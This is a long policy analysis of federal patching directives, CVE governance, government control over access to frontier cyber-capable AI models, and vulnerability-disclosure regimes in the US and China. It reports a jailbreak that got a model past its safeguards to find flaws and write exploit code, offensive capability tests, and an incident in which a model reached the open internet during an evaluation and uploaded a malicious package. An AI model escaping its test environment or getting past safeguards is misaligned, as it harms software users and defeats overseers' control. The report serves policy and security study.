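When CISA tried the new categories at one large agency, only 1 percent of the agency's vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. This is a much better use of staff than treating every listed flaw alike, but an agency with 100,000 vulnerabilities, counting each flaw on each machine separately, would still have to fix 1,000 within three days.

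Beardsley expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. When runZero published its analysis of the directive, 31 flaws on the exploited list already had such a deadline. On one day in August, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, CISA added six more flaws, two with three-day deadlines and four with two-week deadlines. One of the four had a CVE number from 2015, so old flaws can become urgent too.

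Federal deadlines can leave agencies only days to respond. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that on Tuesday 27 October, agencies had until Thursday to deal with flaws that attackers were already exploiting in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

Most organisations are much slower than this. CISA cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the exploited list in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days.

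In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also found that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. Zero-days often fit both descriptions, so the directive will probably do more against attackers who study patches than against those who find flaws first.

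The deadlines also depend on CISA assessing vulnerabilities correctly and on time. For each of about 500 new records a day, CISA has to judge whether an attack can be automated and how much control it gives the attacker. A wrong judgment could turn a three-day deadline into a much longer one.

### Setting an example

The directive binds civilian executive branch agencies. It exempts national security systems and some systems run by the military and intelligence services. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines.

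Hospitals, companies and state governments don't have to follow CISA's patching directive, although the agency encourages them to. Butera told the defence technology association AFCEA that anyone can treat most of CISA's directives as best practice. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck noted that India and Britain had issued similar guidance.

The evidence that setting an example is enough is weak. CISA's list has been free to everyone since 2021 and many private companies use it, yet organisations completed a smaller share of repairs in 2025 than in the year before, according to Verizon. The results might have been worse without the list, but most organisations lacked staff or testing time rather than advice. Wiley also warns that people may mistake the federal schedule for one that every organisation should follow. A hospital that installs an untested update on a scanner within three days could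 disable the scanner.

Government purchasing puts more pressure on suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, brought its new patching rules forward from June 2027 to 7 December 2026 to match the directive. Providers that don't comply can keep their certification under a correction plan until 7 March 2027, after which they lose it. Private customers also benefit when providers use the same systems to serve them. CISA has also told agencies to review their contracts with other suppliers.

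Agencies could publish how many deadlines they met, how many patches caused failures, and how often the checks found an intruder. Other organisations could then judge whether a three-day deadline is practical before trying it.

### Who should control the catalogues

CISA wants to keep the CVE programme in government hands. Nick Andersen, now its acting director, argued for this in a blog post, *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, when he was the agency's cybersecurity chief. CISA also promises that the data will stay free and that no vendor will control it. A single government can act quickly and pay for a service that benefits everyone. It can also miss a contract deadline, and other countries may not trust a catalogue that a US agency formally controls.

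Beardsley worries that Amendment 812 could push other countries towards separate numbering systems after 25 years of work on a shared one. He also sees reason for optimism because foreign scientists work happily with NASA and the US weather agency.

A foundation could take money from several governments and companies, so the programme would not depend on a single contract. Some CVE board members set up the CVE Foundation for this purpose during the 2025 crisis. According to SecurityWeek, CISA argues that the programme should not go private. That argument is good against control by software vendors, who have an interest in how the catalogue describes their flaws, but weaker against a non-profit with several public funders and a cap on each company's contributions. The harder problem is getting those funders to commit for years, since each could hope that the others will pay.

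A network of linked national databases would keep working if any one of them failed. The European Union and China already run their own. But if each database issues its own numbers, someone has to work out which entries describe the same vulnerability. Five databases would need ten sets of cross-references, one for each pair, unless they all used a common numbering system. Someone would have to run and fund that system, as with CVE now.

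The best arrangement is probably one shared numbering system with several funders, and as many national databases as countries want to build on it. Databases can give the same flaw different severity scores without much harm, and another can fill the gaps if NIST falls behind. Duplicate numbers cause more trouble, because a hospital may patch a flaw and still see an open alert under its other number. Amendment 812 would allow foreign contributions, but governments that contributed would probably want more say than a board seat granted at the discretion of CISA's director.

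## Who gets early access to the strongest models

Catalogues and patching deadlines deal with flaws that someone has already found. Access to a strong model affects who finds new flaws first, and in 2026 governments began to influence that access. British and American officials tested how well new models could hack. In June the US government used export law against two Anthropic models, and the company took both offline worldwide for 18 days. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not begin testing a Mythos model until September, five months after the first American companies got one.

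### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests new models. Some of its exercises are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

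Each puzzle tests one skill, so the institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Glasswing members paid $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. At those prices, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, which many criminal groups could afford. The model was still improving as it neared the limit, so a higher limit would probably have helped.

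But the network was an easy target. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once it had access. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

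The rise from three successes to six could be luck. A model with a 45 percent success rate has about a 27 percent chance of three or fewer successes in ten attempts, and about a 26 percent chance of six or more. Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

The institute has also had to keep revising its forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

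### The American test and the limits of testing

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working exploit. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's most capable public model.

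The public version of ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws. According to Anthropic, a model gets three tries at each and can demonstrate up to 16 capabilities. If CAISI's scores are percentages of those 16, Mythos Preview averaged about nine capabilities and the other two models between six and seven. For the public results, Anthropic ran its own models and the test's designers checked the transcripts. A government that tests the models itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's runs.

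Tests like these can show a regulator that one model is well ahead of another. That would help in applying a rule like BSA's, which depends on how far a model surpasses those already available. But the tests have to be hard enough to distinguish the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that GPT-5.5 at first looked close to Mythos Preview partly because both were near the maximum score on the tests people were using. Some sceptics had also been describing an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

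It is much harder to predict from a test how many real attacks a release would cause. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and The Last Ones had no defenders. A test of raw capability also can't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos only to vetted defenders, so a regulator needs to know how well the safeguards work.

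### What the executive order set up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the order that also set up Gold Eagle, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber skills. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models". Officials may share their assessments with developers, but a developer that hasn't seen the threshold for that designation can't predict whether a new model will cross it.

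The order also called for a voluntary framework. As the Federal Register text sets out, it would let a developer do three things:

- Ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
- Give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
- Choose those partners together with the government.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September. The public might get it months later, or never, so the 30 days do not limit the total delay.

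The order also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about these organisations. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so a hospital that doesn't get access can't sue under the order.

Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. Just Security argues that the administration had little choice, since a licensing system would have needed a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress, and the order cites no such law.

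### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under export law instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and other accounts give the following sequence:

- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.
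- 18 June: Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce to explain its decision.
- 23 June: A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.
- 26 June: The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.
- 30 June: Commerce lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The letter did not detail the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The dispute turned out to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

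*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides of the dispute over the jailbreak. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that the jailbreak amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

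If those results are right, the order withheld only what attackers could get elsewhere. But the results are Anthropic's own, and a narrow jailbreak can be a sign that worse ones exist. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, which makes this finding awkward for the government.

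Anthropic blocked the technique with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It stops the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often.

The company and several partners have since started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily they could learn of it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have debated specific criteria.

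### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on its power to tell a company by private letter that it now needs an export licence. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

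It is difficult to treat access to Fable 5 as an export because users never receive the model. They send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The department's best reply is probably that a rival could use access to distil the model. But the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled software, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

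The regulation that Commerce cited was also narrower than the order. It covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied to all foreign nationals, so a hospital technician in Denmark also lost access.

Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the letter became public, thought the legal authority was plausible. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which probably would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it. He also warned that the order could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

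In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead the department to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had skipped a consultation the law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

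R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. That is a good argument about models whose weights anyone can download, but Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, and the company switched it off within hours.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic "no longer" needed a licence to export the models, as quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026). He did not concede that using a model had never been an export. After the letter, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when Glasswing's other partners, at home and abroad, could get access to Mythos 5. It had also promised officials early access to future models and their safeguards, and participation in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

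### After the August deadline

By then the government was influencing other companies' releases too. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. That month Google said it had let officials use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that the White House was also pressing Meta to join the voluntary reviews.

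The request to OpenAI weakens the theory that the June order was simply a punishment for Anthropic. But the request doesn't rule out unequal treatment, because the government never put GPT-5.6 under export controls.

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline, The Next Web reported. The tests and thresholds are classified, and the White House didn't publish the framework even though it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and on 4 August officials discussed it with a group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

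The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The test questions are worth keeping secret because developers could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which skills worry the government most. Officials could still publish the procedure without revealing the tests, including who makes each decision, how long it takes and how a company can challenge it.

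The secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers arguably need the rules most, since they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights.

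Critics in both camps call the result de facto licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued in June that the order amounted to preapproval, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

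This overstates the law, since the order gives no authority for a mandatory licence and Commerce used a separate power against Fable. But it seems right about the incentives. According to Sacks, Anthropic declined a request and then received an export order, and any developer who remembers that will find it hard to treat the next request as optional.

### ENISA's five-month wait

The EU had sought access to Mythos since April. European banks and governments depended on software in which the model had found serious flaws, but no EU institution could see the findings. Anthropic met the European Commission four or five times without reaching a deal. In May the company declined to attend a hearing in the European Parliament, citing short notice, and 30 members of the Parliament called for ENISA to get access. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also pressed for access.

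George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the European Commission in May to offer access to the company's latest model (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

Around the start of June, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Glasswing, but the two sides still had to settle the conditions. Less than two weeks later, Commerce barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5. After Commerce lifted the order, only approved US organisations regained access at first.

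In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency is allowed to use it only for defence, and it didn't get Mythos 5.1, then the newest version. Britain's AI Security Institute didn't have 5.1 either, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which set of safeguards ENISA's copy had, so any results are hard to compare with other testers'.

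By contrast, ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which had never made Mythos generally available and faced US government restrictions, but it does show that a second supplier can improve a government's position.

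The delay probably did less harm than politicians feared. When Microsoft fixes a flaw that Mythos found, its European customers get the patch too. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already patching successfully with weaker models. Any harm was more likely to software made and used mainly in Europe, which American partners had little reason to check, and to ENISA's ability to judge the danger for itself.

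### Dependence on two decisions

ENISA could get access only if Anthropic offered it and the US government didn't block it. European officials could negotiate with the company, but the June order overrode whatever it had offered them. Having skilled testers doesn't remove this dependence. The British institute had published some of the best evidence on Mythos Preview, yet it apparently didn't get access to 5.1 either.

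It isn't clear whether Anthropic or the US government withheld 5.1 from European officials. If the unpublished framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, those officials may be negotiating for access that Anthropic has already agreed not to give.

Unequal access can also affect whose products become safer. Mosk compares Glasswing to an export control because Glasswing gave a strategic technology to firms in some countries and not others. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* connects the new US system with AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without needing another country's permission.

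European law may help somewhat. Since 2 August the EU has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission said it would seek access if necessary. It hasn't said whether this influenced Anthropic. The power to inspect a model is narrower than what ENISA wanted. It lets an inspector check whether a developer has managed the model's risks, but it doesn't entitle a public agency to run the model every day on hospital software.

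### The planned European blueprint

The Commission and ENISA are working on a blueprint for structured access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which they are developing with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service.

Developers have good reason to worry about lending a dangerous model to an agency whose security they can't judge, and the platform could remove that obstacle. A strong model can also cause trouble during testing. In September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. A well-isolated platform would reduce that risk, and developers could inspect it once instead of negotiating security terms for every model.

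Standard terms could also save months if they settle what was unclear in ENISA's case. They should state which model version and safeguards testers get, how soon testers get updates, which national agencies may see the findings, and what happens if a test reveals a serious danger. Staffing may be a problem, since the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act with only 36 people.

But the blueprint can't stop Washington from blocking a model or make a US company offer one. The EU would be safer if the platform also ran models that nobody abroad can switch off. The French companies BNP Paribas and Mistral have begun developing an alternative to Mythos, and CERT-EU has already used publicly available models to find exploitable flaws. The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones is also only about as long as ENISA's wait for access to Mythos.

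## When the state wants to keep a flaw: the US equities process and China's reporting rule

A model that helps ENISA check hospital software can also help an intelligence agency break into that software. Intelligence agencies also want early access to the strongest models, and a flaw is most useful to them while the vendor doesn't know about it. The United States uses a mostly secret procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide which flaws to withhold from vendors. China requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Both systems predate the current AI models, which make it more likely that someone else will find a flaw that a government is keeping secret.

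### Why a government would keep a flaw

Suppose a government analyst, rather than the university researcher, had found the flaw in the invented image library. Police could use it to open a suspect's phone, and spies could use it to enter a foreign ministry's network. But keeping it secret would leave the country's own hospital scanners open to the same attack.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, thought some flaws were worth keeping for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Police have a similar argument. They have turned to hacking tools because encryption locks them out of phones and computers.

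The best-known case against keeping flaws is EternalBlue, a tool that the NSA built around a flaw in Windows and used for years. After a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The group published the tool in April, and in May a worm called WannaCry used it to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. The Washington Times (2017) reported growing concern about such losses when the White House published its rules that November. Schneier on Security (2026), the newsletter of the security expert Bruce Schneier, reported that an iPhone hacking tool that leaked in spring 2026 may also have come from the US government.

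The NSA's role in AI policy sharpens the conflict of interest. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and officials may get those models before other partners do. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). It was already using Mythos 5 in June, when parts of the agency lost access (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also helps run Gold Eagle, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

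### How the United States decides

The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), known as the charter, sets out the public rules. It covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and says the government should disclose them "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

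An agency with such a flaw submits it to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree about what to do, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. The board has members from the Departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, as well as the CIA, the budget office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

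The charter lists four kinds of interest:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch.
- Operations: how much the flaw helps spies, police or the military, and whether they have another way in.
- Business: how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
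- Foreign relations: how other countries would react.

The charter doesn't assign weights to these considerations, so two boards could apply it honestly and reach opposite decisions. The board can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reviews that decision once a year.

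A flaw can bypass the normal process if it is covered by an agreement with a partner or involves a sensitive operation. The agency then reports it directly to the board's chair, under rules in a classified annex. The terms of a purchase can also keep a flaw out of review. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

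The White House published the charter partly in response to calls for openness, according to Inside Privacy. Information about the results of the process is harder to find. A 2019 law requires an annual report to Congress with an unclassified part, and the first figures became public in 2025. They showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had decided to keep in earlier years, but not how many it still held.

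In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, estimated in 2016 with "moderate" confidence that the agency held only dozens of undisclosed flaws, according to Fortune (2016). No comparable public estimate exists for the period since AI made it easier to search for flaws.

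### How long a secret lasts

The charter asks how likely others are to find a flaw, and this can be put into numbers. If others find kept flaws at a constant rate r per year, the chance that a flaw is still secret after t years is:

S(t) = e^(−rt)

If others find a share p of the flaws within one year, and keep finding the remaining flaws at the same rate, that yearly rate is r = −ln(1 − p), and they will have found half after ln 2 / r years. For p = 5.7 percent, r is about 0.059, and finding half takes 0.693 / 0.059, or roughly 12 years. For p = 50 percent, r is 0.693, and finding half takes one year.

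| Found by others within a year | Time until half are found | Still secret after five years | Time until the chance of discovery reaches 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 percent | 11.8 years | 75 percent | 1.8 years |
| 15 percent | 4.3 years | 44 percent | 8 months |
| 20 percent | 3.1 years | 33 percent | 6 months |
| 50 percent | 1 year | 3 percent | 8 weeks |

If an agency keeps 50 flaws, others find about three of them in a year at the lowest rate and 25 at the highest.

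The 5.7 percent figure comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart for the research organisation RAND. They examined more than 200 flaws for which a private group had secretly built exploits, and checked which had since become public. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a much higher figure from more than 4,300 publicly recorded flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software. They found that 15 to 20 percent had been discovered independently by at least two people within a year.

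The studies looked at different kinds of flaws. Bounty hunters often run similar tools on the same browser and report the same easy bugs days apart, while a group that sells or uses exploits prefers flaws that others are unlikely to find soon. A government's stock is probably more like RAND's sample. But RAND could count a flaw as rediscovered only if it became public. If Russia had found a flaw in the sample and kept quiet, RAND would have counted it as still secret.

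Even RAND's data don't fit a constant rate very well. The study put the average life of a flaw at 6.9 years, which at a constant rate would mean that others find about 13.5 percent of flaws in a year. The easiest flaws are found early, and the rest are harder to find. With AI, the rate may also jump whenever a new model comes out, so the next model might find a flaw that people had missed in ten years of searching.

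The 50 percent figure is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the present rate. The danger to users also depends on who finds the flaws. Suppose outsiders find half of the kept flaws within a year, and one in five of the first finders is an attacker. Attackers would then be the first outsiders to find 10 percent of all kept flaws. At RAND's rate, that share would be under 3 percent even if half of the first finders were attackers. So users can face more danger from kept flaws even when AI helps defenders more than attackers.

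A higher rate also makes each flaw less valuable to the agency, since a vendor may patch it before anyone has used it. That gives the agency a reason to disclose the flaw, but also a reason to attack sooner. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev of the best time to use a stockpiled exploit. In that model, the faster an exploit loses its value, the less reason its owner has to wait for an important target.

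### What would show the present rate

The evidence from 2026 shows that more people can search for flaws, but not how often they find the same ones. Google (2026) told a House hearing in June that criminals had used an AI model to help find a zero-day and turn it into an exploit. Google had confirmed only this case but inferred that states were doing the same. Aspen Digital notes that a researcher has found new flaws with Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model.

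Mosk's results suggest less overlap between the flaws that defenders and attackers find. After Glasswing began, the chance that a newly disclosed flaw was already under attack fell by about 70 percent at the partners relative to Chinese firms, while the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Mosk's explanation is that defenders were mostly finding flaws that attackers hadn't found yet. This is weak evidence about government stockpiles of flaws, because a careful intelligence service may use a flaw for years without anyone noticing.

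Anthropic's ledger could supply a better estimate. Its hashes can prove that the company knew about a flaw by a certain date, so researchers could later count how many of the same flaws others reported independently. Suppose Anthropic held 1,000 flaws for an average of three months, or 250 flaw-years, and outsiders reported 40 of them in that time. The rate would be 40 / 250 = 0.16 a year, so others would find about 15 percent of the flaws within a year. The ledger's count of duplicates doesn't give this rate, since it doesn't show who found each flaw first or how long Anthropic had held it.

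The NSA could run the most useful test itself by giving current models the software that contains the flaws it has kept secret, without hints, and counting how many they find. It would have to use isolated machines, and open-weight models would suit this well because no developer would see the results. If a cheap public model finds a flaw in an afternoon, the agency should assume that others will find it too. If the models miss a flaw, that is weaker evidence that others will miss it, since an attacker might search longer or use a better model.

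### Daniel's case for a different process

Michael Daniel, who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, oversaw the equities process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. In *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026), he and Healey argue that the coming flood of AI-found flaws requires changes to how the United States keeps flaws for offensive operations. They do not oppose such operations in principle, and point out that most governments conduct them. They also note that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that the vendor should know.

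The numbers support Daniel's view. The process led to 39 disclosures in 2023, whereas Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 new candidate flaws between September and November 2026. A government that searched at a tenth of that scale would have hundreds of flaws a month to consider. Discussing 300 of them for half an hour each would take the board 150 hours a month. The annual review of kept flaws is also too slow if others find half of them within a year. The security firm Rapid7 has also called for updates to the process, and for AI companies to describe their models' capabilities in a standard way, which would help officials judge what others can find.

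A faster process could sort most flaws by rule. For example, the government could send a flaw straight to the vendor if a publicly available model can find it, and the board could review the rest. Officials would have to repeat the test after each major model release, because a flaw that only the NSA could find in March might be easy to find by June.

Such a rule would mostly deprive intelligence agencies of flaws that they were likely to lose anyway. The agencies would probably still object that it takes away tools just as they become scarce. According to *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that software companies could use AI to find and patch flaws until few useful exploits are left. Agencies would then value each remaining flaw more.

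Maintainers might also object. They already have thousands of reports of unpatched flaws, and a government that reported every flaw it holds could make the backlog worse. It would help more by sending a tested patch with each report.

Disclosure also gives attackers a patch to study, and Schneier on Security (2026) warns that users now have to install updates immediately. Landolt and colleagues describe an economic model by Canann in which disclosure makes people better off only if attackers can find zero-days cheaply and enough users install patches. AI makes the first condition more likely, but the second is still doubtful for hospitals.

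The increase in AI-found flaws may also be temporary. Schneier expects their number to rise and then fall as models run out of flaws to find. If so, a permanent new bureaucracy would be a mistake, but a sorting rule would still take little effort to keep.

### China's two-day rule

China's rule on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that supplies such a product in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report must name the affected product and versions and describe the flaw's technical features and likely harm. The company doesn't need a patch by then and usually won't have one.

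Researchers have no general duty to report to the ministry, although the rule encourages them to. It does restrict what they can do with a flaw:

- They may not publish it before the vendor has a fix, unless they agree this with the vendor and the authorities assess it first.
- They may not publish tools made for exploiting it.
- They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier.
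- During major national events, they need the police ministry's permission to publish.

The stated purpose of China's rule is to prevent security risks by regulating how people find, report, fix and publish flaws. Parts of it are ordinary good practice, such as requiring vendors to keep a channel open for reports, fix flaws promptly and tell affected users. A ministry that hears about a flaw early can also warn power companies or press a slow vendor, while a coordinator like CERT/CC can only try to persuade the vendor.

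The ministry has enforced its demand for early notice. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4j flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which was normal coordinated disclosure and allowed under the rule. But Alibaba hadn't told the ministry promptly, so the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months.

Evidence suggests that Chinese intelligence benefits from the reporting rule. In the 2023 Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand*, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares vulnerability reports with China's national emergency response centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. In 2022 Microsoft said that a rise in zero-day attacks from China probably reflected the rule's first full year.

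This shows that spies have a route to the reports and a reason to use it, but doesn't prove that any particular report led to an attack. The rise Microsoft saw could also have come from better detection or more hacking overall, and Chinese state hackers used zero-days well before 2021.

AI makes the rule more valuable to any agency with access to the reports. When Chinese companies use models to search their own code, they pay for the search and must report each serious finding to the ministry within two days. But the rule doesn't appear to have stopped publication. Mosk found that after Glasswing's launch, Chinese firms published more of their own flaws than before, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products.

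### Whether finders can trust the system

Unlike China's rule, the US process mainly concerns flaws that the government finds or buys itself, so a researcher can go straight to the vendor without involving any agency. It is unclear whether CISA's promise to keep reports away from the equities board covers everything that arrives through the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, so a careful finder might still avoid it.

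A finder who reports to a vendor in China can't keep the flaw from the state for more than two days. In the invented example, the coordinator shares the image library's fix with device makers on 28 April. A Chinese phone maker among them would have to tell the ministry by 30 April, 19 days before the embargo ends. Excluding the phone maker would protect the secret, but its customers would have no patch when the flaw became public.

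Microsoft runs a programme that warns security firms about coming patches. In 2025, attacks on its SharePoint software raised suspicions of a leak from the programme. Microsoft then stopped giving sample exploit code in advance to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, including China. Those firms would instead get a written description at the same time as the patch.

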